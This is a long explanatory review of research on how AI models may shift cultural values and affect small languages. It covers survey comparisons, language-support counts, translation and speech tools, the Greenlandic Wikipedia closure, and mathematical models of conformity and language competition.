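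On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. By topic, it was widest on marriage and women's careers. But when users asked whether to challenge their manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers would suggest.

The average gap is hard to interpret because ratings of advice and survey answers are different kinds of measurement. For instance, the study compares advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce, but someone may accept divorce and still expect parents to choose a spouse. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata takes this as a sign that the models reproduce an outdated stereotype of Japan. But Japan had the highest individualism score of the ten countries and Nigeria had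 the lowest, so a model that gave everyone similar advice would produce a similar pattern.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on the same everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. For example, an answer to someone struggling with a loss might mention the support of their faith or remind them that healing takes time.

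In all five countries, people's preferences varied widely on both axes of the map. The team also had 21 models answer the same requests 20 times each, and the English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression sides. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range, meaning they scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models. The models' answers varied less than the preferences of people in the United States alone, so the mismatch isn't just between Western and non-Western countries.

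The 41% figure describes each person's average position, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked what the models wrote. The main analysis also leaves out the cases where people chose Llama's default answer. GPT-4o sorted the models' answers, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time on the answers that the team had selected and labelled for the survey.

Narrow answers can also limit what developers learn about users. Developers often train models on people's choices among several answers, and if all the answers are secular, a preference for a religious one never appears in the data. When Zhang and colleagues took four separate answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases and survival values in 30%. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help. When they asked for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request,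 the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. In separate tests, they trained models to favour each end of the two axes. Training with ordinary sets of answers made little difference, but models trained with the more varied sets gave answers that fitted the target values better than the original models' answers about 70% to 90% of the time. The narrow range therefore seems to be a default that developers can change.

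Newer models can also describe other countries' values when asked, though their descriptions are somewhat out of date. Daryani and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the survey. The estimates were generally close to each country's latest survey results but lagged them by several years. The models also understated how much countries had changed and rarely reproduced reversals. If people relied on such answers to learn what their compatriots believe, AI could slow changes in a country's values without making those values more Western.

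Models from different countries may not favour the same values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritised autonomy while Chinese models favoured harmony. If Chinese users mostly chose Chinese models and Americans chose American ones, AI might make values more uniform within each country while keeping the two countries different. This result seems to conflict with Nguyen and Ahmad's map, which has Chinese models on the self-expression side, but the two studies used different tests.

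### Prompts in other languages

Changing the language of a prompt can change the answer. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that GPT's answers emphasized relationships and context more in Chinese, and the individual and analysis more in English. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute these findings. When prompted in English rather than Chinese, models rated the same symptoms of depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist, according to *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*.

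A model's answers can differ reliably between languages without reflecting the values of the people who speak them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Chinese state media in the training data may be one reason. If so, the answers would reflect what the government publishes, which may differ from what Chinese speakers think.

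In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. They measured how far each answer moved from the model's English answer, and whether it moved towards the answers of people surveyed in that language.

| What the prompt contained | Average movement, by model (0 to 1) | Net movement towards local people's answers, by model |
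|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | 0.11 to 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| The same, plus the user's country | 0.15 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| The same, with a request to predict how someone from that country would answer | 0.21 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

Using the local language alone changed the answers but brought them hardly any closer to local opinion, and it moved Qwen's answers further away. Asking the models to predict local answers worked better, especially on religion, but closed only a small part of the initial distance of about 0.31 to 0.37. Some of that distance is unavoidable because the models gave a single answer to each question, which cannot match a divided population. Smaller models for Arabic, Russian and Hindi did not predict local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so a model's local origin does not guarantee a better match.

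Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same scenarios in English and Russian, each with two acceptable courses of action, and found only small effects of language. The share of secular or "emancipative" choices (those that favour personal freedom over obedience) shifted by about three or four percentage points on average. The model's role had a larger effect. Across twenty models, the share was 80% when they judged someone else's behaviour but 57% when they acted for a user. The options always appeared in the same order, which could distort these percentages, but the comparison between languages is safer because both used that order.

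In Jeripity Venkata's study, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the user's own language than in English, while Gemini's was slightly more individualist. For GPT-5.4, the language made no significant difference once the user had named a country. People who write in their own language therefore can't rely on getting answers that fit local values, although Zhang and colleagues found that answers leaned less toward secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models' answers became more traditional.

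### Do users' own values move?

AI answers that favor certain values change a population's values only if users adopt them. Tao and colleagues cite research showing that writing with a language model can affect people's beliefs and the opinions they express, at least briefly. In a well-known experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. Its suggestions affected both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

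Other effects have lasted longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. But the model was deliberately trying to change a factual belief. If someone asks a chatbot how to handle a disagreement with their father, their view of what children owe their parents may be harder to shift.

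Even a lasting influence would not necessarily make countries' values more alike. Suppose support for a personal freedom is 20 on a 100-point scale in one country and 70 in another, and AI answers reflect a position of 80. If AI moves everyone 5% of the way towards that position, the first country rises to 23 and the second to 70.5, so the gap narrows from 50 to 47.5. If only people in the second country use AI, the gap widens to 50.5. A Western lean in AI could therefore make values diverge if the heaviest users live in countries that already hold Western values.

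The history of mass media gives reason to doubt that exposure to another culture is enough to make values converge. American films and television reached much of the world in the same decades that national values diverged. Jackson and Medvedev note that people often prefer local programmes, and that there is no clear evidence that foreign media lead viewers to accept foreign values. Some theorists expect contact with Western culture to make countries assert their own identity more strongly. Education may be a closer parallel to AI, since a chatbot can teach and answer personal questions. Jackson and Medvedev cite research in which people with more schooling were culturally closer to Americans, although the correlation doesn't show that schooling was the cause.

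USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* presents the case for a larger effect. In an opinion piece based on earlier studies, Daryani and other researchers argue that values are subject to the same feedback loop between users and training data that Sourati and colleagues proposed for language and reasoning. The loop is plausible, but the argument assumes that small influences accumulate over years. They might instead fade between conversations or be outweighed by family, religion and politics.

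None of the studies described here tracked AI users' values in several countries over years, so they can't settle which of these happens. To find out, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly, record what they use AI for and compare them with similar people who seldom use it. They would also need to include countries whose values are far from the models' defaults, because a pull towards those defaults should be easiest to detect there.

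## Does AI speed up or slow down the loss of small languages?

Parents often stop speaking a language to their children because another one looks more useful. AI could strengthen or weaken that belief. If chatbots work well only in large languages, speakers of a small language have to switch languages to use them, and their own language loses some of its uses and perhaps its prestige. But if cheap translation and speech tools let people deal with a bank, a clinic or a school in the language they speak at home, they have less reason to give it up.

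Some researchers think AI can both speed up and slow down the loss of small languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech-recognition system built at Meta. Its developers argue that a lack of digital tools pushes younger speakers towards dominant languages, and that even modest speech recognition could make oral archives searchable and help to revive a declining language.

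Roads and schooling are linked to language endangerment, perhaps because both bring people into contact with a dominant language. A chatbot on a phone might create the same contact in a village that no road reaches, though this is still a hypothesis. The analogy is imperfect because a road takes people to a town where few others speak their language, while people can use a chatbot at home and developers can teach it the village's language. If the analogy holds, languages that AI handles badly should decline faster after AI arrives than similar languages that it handles well.

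### Where developers put their effort

In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) looked for AI models and datasets in 6,003 languages. They used archived copies of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, for each December from 2020 to 2025.

When languages are ranked by number of models, the count falls steeply, and even more steeply after about rank 116. Up to that rank, a language with twice the rank number of another has about 54% as many models. Beyond it, the figure is only about 31%. Nearly all the languages ranked above the 116 mark are official languages of states or international bodies. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has an equal share and 1 when a single language has everything, was 0.91. Counting only resources made for one language raised it to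 0.97.

The number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in the number of models across languages. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Several Sámi languages in Finland also have many models for their size, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to European support for minority languages. Languages with a Bible translation tend to have more models too, probably because developers can match the translation sentence by sentence with Bibles in other languages.

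Occhini and colleagues' main claim is that inequality between languages is growing exponentially. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each. But a gap in numbers can widen even when the smaller language is growing at a faster rate. If English goes from 10,000 models to 40,000 and a small language goes from one to five, the gap quadruples although the small language grew fivefold. A family that wants to use its own language needs one tool that works. Another thousand English models hardly affect its choice of language, and Occhini and colleagues say that extra English models add little.

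The count also measures effort rather than quality, and it leaves out the closed models behind products such as ChatGPT. One model can cover hundreds of languages, so many can gain support at once. Occhini and colleagues estimated how many speakers had at least one conversational model in their language, and found that this number rose sharply almost immediately, whereas mobile phones and computers spread slowly at first. But they had only five years of data, so the shape of the curve is uncertain.

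The team also combined 29 features of each language into an index called EQUATE, which estimates how feasible it would be to develop AI for that language. The features cover existing data and models, internet infrastructure, and social and economic conditions, and a survey of experts helped set their weights. By this measure, 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, have fewer than three models each even though the conditions for building more are in place. This suggests much of the neglect is a matter of priorities and could be reversed. A high score doesn't mean that a language's speakers want AI tools.

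### How much worse AI works in small languages

The best current models still do worse in *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text or speech for AI systems to learn from. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate a text through a sequence of languages and back. Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages, 91.6 on medium-resource ones and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The gap was much larger for GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, which averaged 79.0 on high-resource sequences and 27.8 on low-resource ones.

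The low-resource average comes from only two sequences, on which Gemini scored 86.2 and 72.6, so the result depends heavily on which languages the test includes. The result also dates from April 2026, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

AI models already do about as well in some African languages as in English on easier tasks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that, on average, every model it covered did better in English than in African languages. But Gemini 2.0 identified a text's topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. All four languages have millions of speakers. Tests seldom include the languages closest to disappearing, because too little text exists in them to build a test.

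Even people who speak English well may have a reason to ask AI about local customs in their own language, provided the model knows it reasonably well. *CulturALL* (2026) posed practical problems set in particular cultures, in 14 languages. Accuracy was 36.4% when the prompts were translated into English, about eight points lower than with the original prompts, possibly because the translation lost some of the local context.

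### Which language people use with AI

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) is the largest study of language choice in real conversations. It covers 686,722 conversations between Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories, from April to September 2024. Daepp works for Microsoft, but the study is more reliable than a survey because it records what people did instead of asking them.

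In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who mainly wrote in English was generally lower than the share of the population that knows English, but in Africa, Asia and Oceania it was often higher. African languages were almost absent. When models scored below about 65% in a language on a multilingual exam, that language usually had less than a hundredth of English's use. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. 15 models averaged 65% in the European and American languages tested, 58% in the Asian ones and 41% in the five African ones.

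This is consistent with people switching to English because AI worked badly in their own language, but there are other explanations. People who used a chatbot regularly in 2024 probably knew more English than their neighbours. Schoolwork was the most common use in two-thirds of the countries, and many African schools teach in English. Some people also seldom write in their home language, with or without AI. The study cannot separate these explanations, and models have improved in many languages since 2024.

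*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar et al., 2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, two Caribbean islands where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and a creole with roughly 250,000 to 350,000 speakers. The creole is called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. The students most often used it with family and friends, Dutch at university, and English with AI.

Each student then had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, both mostly in English. Papiamentu or Spanish made up 15% of messages when the topic was university and 24% when it was local food and culture. The chatbot opened both conversations in English, which may have raised its share. The cultural topic always came second, so some of the increase could reflect growing familiarity with the chatbot. In one exchange, a student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, and the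 chatbot replied in Spanish. The student then switched to English to tell it to speak Papiamentu.

Papiamentu is in good health in Curaçao, where 79% of people speak mainly the creole at home. For these students, chatbots are a new setting in which English had the advantage from the start, so the creole hasn't necessarily lost a use it once had. It would lose one if students began asking a chatbot in English for the recipes and advice they used to get from a grandmother in Papiamentu.

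ChatGPT's users worldwide have become less dependent on English. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now write mainly in another language, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The share of users writing in Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese has grown fastest since July 2023. This growth ranking covers only languages with at least a million active users, so it leaves out almost every language at risk.

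This trend could even add to the pressure on small languages, because their main competitor is often a national language. A Quechua speaker in Peru who uses ChatGPT in Spanish has switched away from Quechua but counts as a non-English user. Better AI in Uzbek helps people keep using Uzbek instead of Russian or English, but it may also give speakers of Karakalpak, a smaller language of Uzbekistan, another reason to use Uzbek. A study that measures only switching to English will miss both cases.

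The language a person types in also doesn't fully show where the answer comes from. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* reports an analytics firm's finding that ChatGPT ran at least one background web search in English for nearly 78% of non-English prompts.

Other people respond to poor language support by not using AI. Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab compared 147 countries and economies in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025). Where low-resource languages predominate, the share of people using AI was about 20% lower than income, electricity, internet access and age would predict. The lab attributes this shortfall to language, though other differences between countries may contribute. People who don't use AI miss its benefits, but AI also gives them no direct reason to change the language they speak.

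### Speech and translation tools for 1,600 languages

Speech recognition matters especially for small languages because many have little or no written tradition. Keren and colleagues' system covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognition system had supported before. It is more accurate for languages with more hours of transcribed speech to train on. The character error rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per 100 in the correct text. It averaged 3.1% for the 249 languages with more than 50 hours and 18% for the 546 languages with less than ten.

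If 18% of characters were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 63% of five-letter words would contain a mistake. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share is probably lower, but someone would still have to correct every transcript. Accuracy also varied widely among the 546 languages with the least data. The error rate was below 10% for 195 of them (36%), compared with about 95% of the languages with more data. Many recordings of small languages are of people reading religious texts aloud, and a system trained on them may be less accurate at transcribing a noisy family dinner.

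A speaker can also add a language that the system wasn't trained on by giving it a few recordings with transcripts. The results are less accurate than for languages in the training data, but a community doesn't have to wait for a company to choose its language.

Meta followed this with a translation system for about the same number of languages, which Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe in *Omnilingual MT*. They tested translation into English on Bible verses in 1,560 languages. The system reached a "passable" standard, conveying the core meaning of most sentences, for an estimated 440 of them, up from 221 for Meta's earlier system. Only about 130 reached the higher standard of "good", roughly as many as before. The team made these estimates by converting an automatic score into likely human ratings, and results could differ for ordinary conversation.

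Translation into small languages is harder, because a model may recognize words that it cannot put together correctly. Earlier models' output was close to random for all but 300 to 400 languages. The new system did better than that for about 1,200. Alastruey and colleagues say that none of their automatic measures can adequately judge whether the sentences are grammatical or natural, so they also asked people to rate translations for 57 pairs of source and target languages, on a scale where 5 is perfect.

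| Direction of translation | Pairings | Comparison system | Omnilingual MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between higher-resource languages | 16 | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| From a lower-resource to a higher-resource language | 15 | 2.69 | 3.26 |
| From a higher-resource to a lower-resource language | 18 | 1.61 | 2.99 |
| Between lower-resource languages | 8 | 2.66 | 2.96 |

Translation into lower-resource languages improved the most, with average quality rising from nearly useless to rough but often understandable. Some language pairs still failed. For example, most translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, received the lowest possible rating with both systems.

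At this quality, a Tzotzil speaker can't rely on the tool for a letter from a clinic. Speakers of better-served languages may get the gist of the letter but shouldn't trust the tool for the dose of a medicine. The optimistic story requires better tools, because parents will keep a language on account of them only if they work when something important is at stake. Occhini and colleagues warn that high counts of supported languages can hide poor service, and that funders may then see less need for projects run with the communities.

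### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Translation that is good enough to look right can do damage when people publish it. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) describes this problem on Wikipedia, which has editions in more than 340 languages. Many of the smaller editions have filled up with machine-translated articles. Volunteers who worked on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

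The article opens with Kenneth Wehr, a German enthusiast for Greenland who had begun managing the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier. He first deleted almost everything in it. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had used translation tools to write much of the content, and Eurac Research's *Greenland* notes that many pages looked plausible only to outsiders. They contained invented words, broken grammar and absurd factual errors.

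On September 12, 2025, a member of the committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, although the language has roughly 60,000 speakers. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, produced nonsense that the only active administrator had to keep finding and deleting. The committee member also mentioned an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland and judged that keeping the edition open could harm the language.

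AI was only part of the reason for the closure, because the edition had never had enough fluent writers and machine-made articles filled the gap. Greenlandic itself did not collapse. It is an official language with schools, newspapers and broadcasters. Greenland lost an encyclopedia that few of its people used, which is quite different from children no longer learning the language.

The larger worry is that future AI systems will learn from the bad text. Someone translates English articles into a small language with a poor tool and publishes them on Wikipedia, where no fluent reader corrects them. Developers then train new models on these articles, errors included, because there is little else online in that language. People use those models to produce more articles, and the process repeats.

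The same amount of bad translation affects a small language much more than a large one. If a small language has two million words of good text online and enthusiasts add a million words of bad translation, a third of its online text is bad. The same million words would be a negligible share of the online text in English. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, told MIT Technology Review that AI models for small languages will reflect what is in Wikipedia, and that he found it hard to imagine this would have no consequences.

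Experiments with larger languages show that rare forms can drop out of such a loop. Vanmassenhove describes earlier work in which translation systems favoured the French masculine *président* over the feminine *présidente*. When the researchers trained systems on machine output over several rounds, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. In a language with few texts, a much larger share of the vocabulary and grammar is rare enough to be at risk.

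None of these accounts measures how much bad Wikipedia text reached a particular model or how much worse it made that model. Developers can filter their data or pay fluent speakers to write new text, as Meta did for some of the languages in its translation system. But filtering is hardest for the smallest languages, because few people can recognize a bad sentence in them.

Wikipedia can also help a small language if competent speakers write the articles. National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction?* partly credits Wikipedia for the revival of Inari Sámi in northern Finland. Fabrizio Brecciaroli, a leading figure in that revival, is an Italian who took a five-year online course in the language. Like Wehr, he came from outside the community, so the contrast with Greenland has less to do with where contributors come from than with whether enough of them know the language.

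### Whether children still learn the language

Researchers who expect harm often start from the fact that most languages are absent from digital life. Vanmassenhove cites an estimate that about 95% of languages face "digital language death", meaning they never gain a real presence online. At a conference in Mexico City in September 2026, Manuel Mager Hois of Universidad Iberoamericana described a growing gap between the major languages and the Indigenous languages of the Americas (Artdaily, *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages*, 2026).

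Absence from the internet is different from loss of speakers. Neko still has young speakers in Papua New Guinea, although a chatbot has probably never been useful to them in that language. Conversely, a language could have no speakers under sixty even if it had an excellent machine translator and a large digital archive.

Settling the question would require measuring whether parents pass their language on to their children, which none of the studies described here did. They counted models, scored translations or recorded which language people typed. A student who writes to a chatbot in English may still speak Papiamentu to a child ten years later, and a parent may raise a child in Spanish while using a translation app every day.

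It is also early to look for an effect. Children born when ChatGPT appeared, in November 2022, have just turned four, and few of their parents used a chatbot during those first years. Many countries ask about language only in a census every ten years. If AI has already changed which language some parents speak at home, the change may not show up in official figures until the 2030s.

Researchers could start collecting the evidence now. Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of better models as a natural experiment, to see whether people use AI more once it works in their language. Researchers could study families the same way, by recording which language parents speak to young children before and after good AI support arrives, and comparing similar languages that gain it at different times.

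Comparing languages with and without AI support would need care, because developers tend to choose languages that already have texts, schools and active supporters, and these might do better anyway. Researchers would also have to find out which language households use with AI, since a good tool in the home language has little chance of helping if everyone keeps using the national one.

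## Could AI that serves each user well still reduce diversity?

Several mathematical models show that AI could, in theory, reduce diversity even if it makes no mistakes, because people who each make a sensible choice can end up more alike than any of them would like. But these models do not establish whether their assumptions describe real people, and experiments on AI systems alone do not show what users do. There is little direct evidence that these long-run effects occur in people.

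### Writers who share an AI

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent each writer's style as a set of shares, one for each feature of language. For example, a writer might introduce a contrast with "but" 90% of the time and with "however" 10% of the time. The AI's output has shares of its own. Each writer also has a preferred style, which never changes. Every time writers use the AI, their actual style moves part of the way towards a target:

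new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI's style

The number α sets how quickly a writer adapts, and λ sets how strongly they conform. At λ = 0 they end up with their preferred style, and at λ = 1 with the AI's. Diversity is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of writers.

Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- **Fixed:** everyone uses the same AI, which never changes.
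- **Retrained:** everyone uses the same AI, but developers keep updating it on what the writers produce.
- **Personalized:** each writer has a separate copy, which learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone. The writer's own part is ρ.

Suppose Ana prefers "but" 90% of the time and Ben 50%, while the AI starts at 20%. Both have λ = 0.5, and in the personalized case ρ is two-thirds. Their styles eventually settle at these shares of "but":

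| Arrangement | AI | Ana | Ben | Gap between Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Fixed | 20% | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Retrained | 70% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Personalized | 80% for Ana, 60% for Ben | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

Retraining moves the AI to a point between the two writers, so both stay closer to the way they like to write. But the gap between them is the same as with the fixed AI. Ana's and Ben's targets contain an equal amount of the AI's style, which cancels out when we subtract one from the other. The gap is therefore (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferred styles, wherever the AI is. With personalization, the gap is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the original gap, and it returns to the full 40 points if each copy learns only from its own user.

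This result counts against the idea that retraining AI on AI-influenced writing must, by itself, make people more and more alike, but it depends on people's preferences never changing. If children learned to write from AI-assisted text and formed their preferences from it, each generation could start out more alike than the last.

The result also holds only if everyone conforms equally. In simulations with 100 writers and ten features, where λ varied at random between writers, the retrained AI left less diversity than the fixed one. Writers who conform strongly end up close to the AI. If the AI is retrained, this also brings them close to the other writers, while a fixed AI may be far from the group. Personalization again preserved more diversity. The average divergence started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.057 when the copies learned only from the whole group, 0.095 when ρ was two-thirds,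 and 0.171 when each copy learned only from its own user.

In the personalized simulations, diversity fell below its final level within about five steps and then partly recovered. All the copies started identical and took time to learn their users' styles. If real assistants work this way, an experiment that lasts one afternoon could overstate the permanent loss.

### The conformity externality

Writers can also choose how much to conform. Thejaswi and colleagues give each writer three motives: a reward b for writing close to the AI's style, which readers may find clear and polished; a cost c for departing from their preferred style; and a value θ for being distinguishable from other writers. Let u = 1 − λ be the share of their difference from the AI's style that a writer keeps. If all writers have the same motives and start equally far from the AI's style, then, apart from a constant factor:

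payoff = −bu² − c(1 − u)² + θu² + θ × (average of the other writers' u²)

The last two terms are the value of contrast, which depends on how far both people in a pair stand from the common norm. Writers control only their own u, so they ignore the last term and maximize their payoff at u = c/(b + c − θ), provided b is greater than θ. But each writer's u also affects everyone else's payoff. Counting that benefit subtracts another θ from the denominator, so the best choice for the group is u = c/(b + c − 2θ), provided b is greater than 2θ. For smaller b, the group does best if nobody conforms.

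Writers therefore conform too much. The cause is a *conformity externality*, the loss that one person's move towards a common norm imposes on others who valued the difference.

With b = 3, θ = 1 and c = 1, each writer conforms at 2/3 and keeps a share u = 1/3 of their difference, while the socially optimal level of conformity is 1/2. Thejaswi and colleagues measure diversity here by squared distances, so it is proportional to u², and the optimum would have (1/2)²/(1/3)² = 2.25 times as much diversity. With b = 1.5, everyone conforms at 1/3 although the optimum is zero, and diversity at the optimum would again be 2.25 times as high.

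The two cases are very different for the writers. With b = 3, the payoff is −1 if nobody conforms, −0.56 if everyone chooses for themselves and −0.50 at the optimum. Writers gain from the AI's norm and miss only a ninth of the possible benefit. With b = 1.5, they would all be better off if nobody conformed, as these payoffs show:

| | Others keep their styles | Others conform at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
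| This writer keeps their style | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| This writer conforms at 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

This writer does better by conforming, whatever the others do. Every writer reasons the same way, so they all conform and each gets 0.11 instead of 0.50. Holding out alone doesn't help, because the holdout has lost the contrast with the others and also gives up the reward for conforming.

Nobody has calibrated these values to data. If people place no value on being distinguishable (θ = 0), the externality disappears and conformity is just useful standardization. Thejaswi and colleagues also assume that each writer differs from the norm in a separate direction, such as one in punctuation and another in vocabulary. If two writers share the same quirks, the effect can reverse, because the less conventional writer stands out more when the other conforms further.

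That exception matters for dialects because their speakers share many features. Speakers may also want to sound like their neighbours and unlike outsiders, but the payoff counts difference from a neighbour the same as difference from an outsider. The model also leaves out the influence of teachers, friends and books, and the preferences of readers, who might enjoy the variety or prefer the uniform text. It proves that AI can help each writer and still leave the group worse off, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

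### A shared algorithm in hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already proved a similar result about employers. They show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. People usually fear that an unexpected failure in a shared algorithm will affect everyone at once, much as one disease can wipe out a crop in a monoculture, where farmers grow only that crop.

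In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. Suppose three people apply and only one is good. A firm's own staff rank that person first two-thirds of the time, and the algorithm does so three-quarters of the time. Otherwise, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

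If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, and one of the firms gets the good candidate 87.5% of the time. If both rely on their staff, the figure is 91.7%, because if one firm makes a mistake, the other still judges the candidates afresh. Yet each firm has a reason to use the algorithm, because doing so raises its own chance of getting the good candidate from 45.8% to 51.0% if the other firm relies on staff, and from 42.7% to 43.8% if the other firm uses the algorithm.

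The harm depends on how good the algorithm is. In this example, once it ranks the good candidate first more than five-sixths of the time, two firms that share it do better than two that rely on staff. The harm also requires the staff's mistakes to be independent, because separate judgements add less when recruiters at both firms have the same prejudices.

The damage may also be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a broader hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. According to Thejaswi and colleagues, the paper proves that self-interested choices can reduce welfare by at most a factor of two. The diversity ratio in their own model has no such general limit and can grow as θ becomes large relative to c. But this ratio compares amounts of diversity, not welfare, so a large ratio does not necessarily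 mean a large loss to anyone.

### How one language displaces another

People gain from speaking the same language as those around them, so the choice of a language works differently from the choice of a style. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, proposed a simple model of this competition. Let x be the share of a population that speaks language X, while everyone else speaks Y. Then x changes at the rate:

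dx/dt = v × [(1 − x) × x^a × s − x × (1 − x)^a × (1 − s)]

The first term in the brackets is the flow of people from Y to X, and the second is the flow from X to Y. The status of X, s, ranges from 0 to 1 and represents the social and economic opportunities X offers. The exponent a sets how strongly people respond to the number of speakers, and v sets the overall speed.

If a is greater than 1, the flows balance at a tipping point where x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a − 1)). Above it, X attracts more people than it loses, which makes it more attractive still, until everyone speaks it. Below it, X loses speakers until none are left. The population could in principle stay exactly at the tipping point, but any disturbance would push it off, so one language always dies.

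Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to records from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. The exponent averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At 1.31, the tipping point is 50% for a language with a status of 0.5, about 66% at 0.45 and 79% at 0.40. A small change in status can therefore decide whether a local language spoken by 70% of a district would spread to everyone, as it would at 0.45, or disappear, as it would at 0.40.

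Both languages can survive if a is less than 1, because a language's attraction then grows more slowly than its number of speakers. But *Analytic solution of a model of language competition with bilingualism* (2013) notes that no study of real data had found the conditions this requires. The model's good fit to past declines is only moderate evidence for it, because Abrams and Strogatz adjusted four numbers for each region. They also sometimes had only one census and inferred the trend by comparing age groups within it.

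The model also assumes that everyone mixes freely and speaks exactly one language. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledge that bilingual societies exist, but suggest that their two language groups mostly lived apart until recently. They also found that both languages can survive if a policy responds to one language's decline by raising its status.

Later versions add bilinguals, and *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) reviews several. In one by Mira and colleagues, some people who take up the other language keep their first, and bilinguals help attract people to both. Both languages can then survive indefinitely if enough people keep their first language and the two languages have similar status. When fitted to data from Galicia, in northwestern Spain, this version predicts that a bilingual population will persist in the region as a whole, though Galician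 could disappear from some areas. However, the same data are consistent with a wide range of final shares of speakers.

Adding bilinguals to the model doesn't guarantee that both languages survive. In Minett and Wang's version, only people who speak a single language attract others, and one language still dies. Seoane and Mira trace the difference in outcomes to how people see bilinguals. A Spanish speaker has a reason to learn Galician if they regard their bilingual neighbours as Galician speakers, but not if they see them as just more people who understand Spanish. For both languages to survive, bilinguals must also rarely give up one of them, for example because speaking both has its own advantages.

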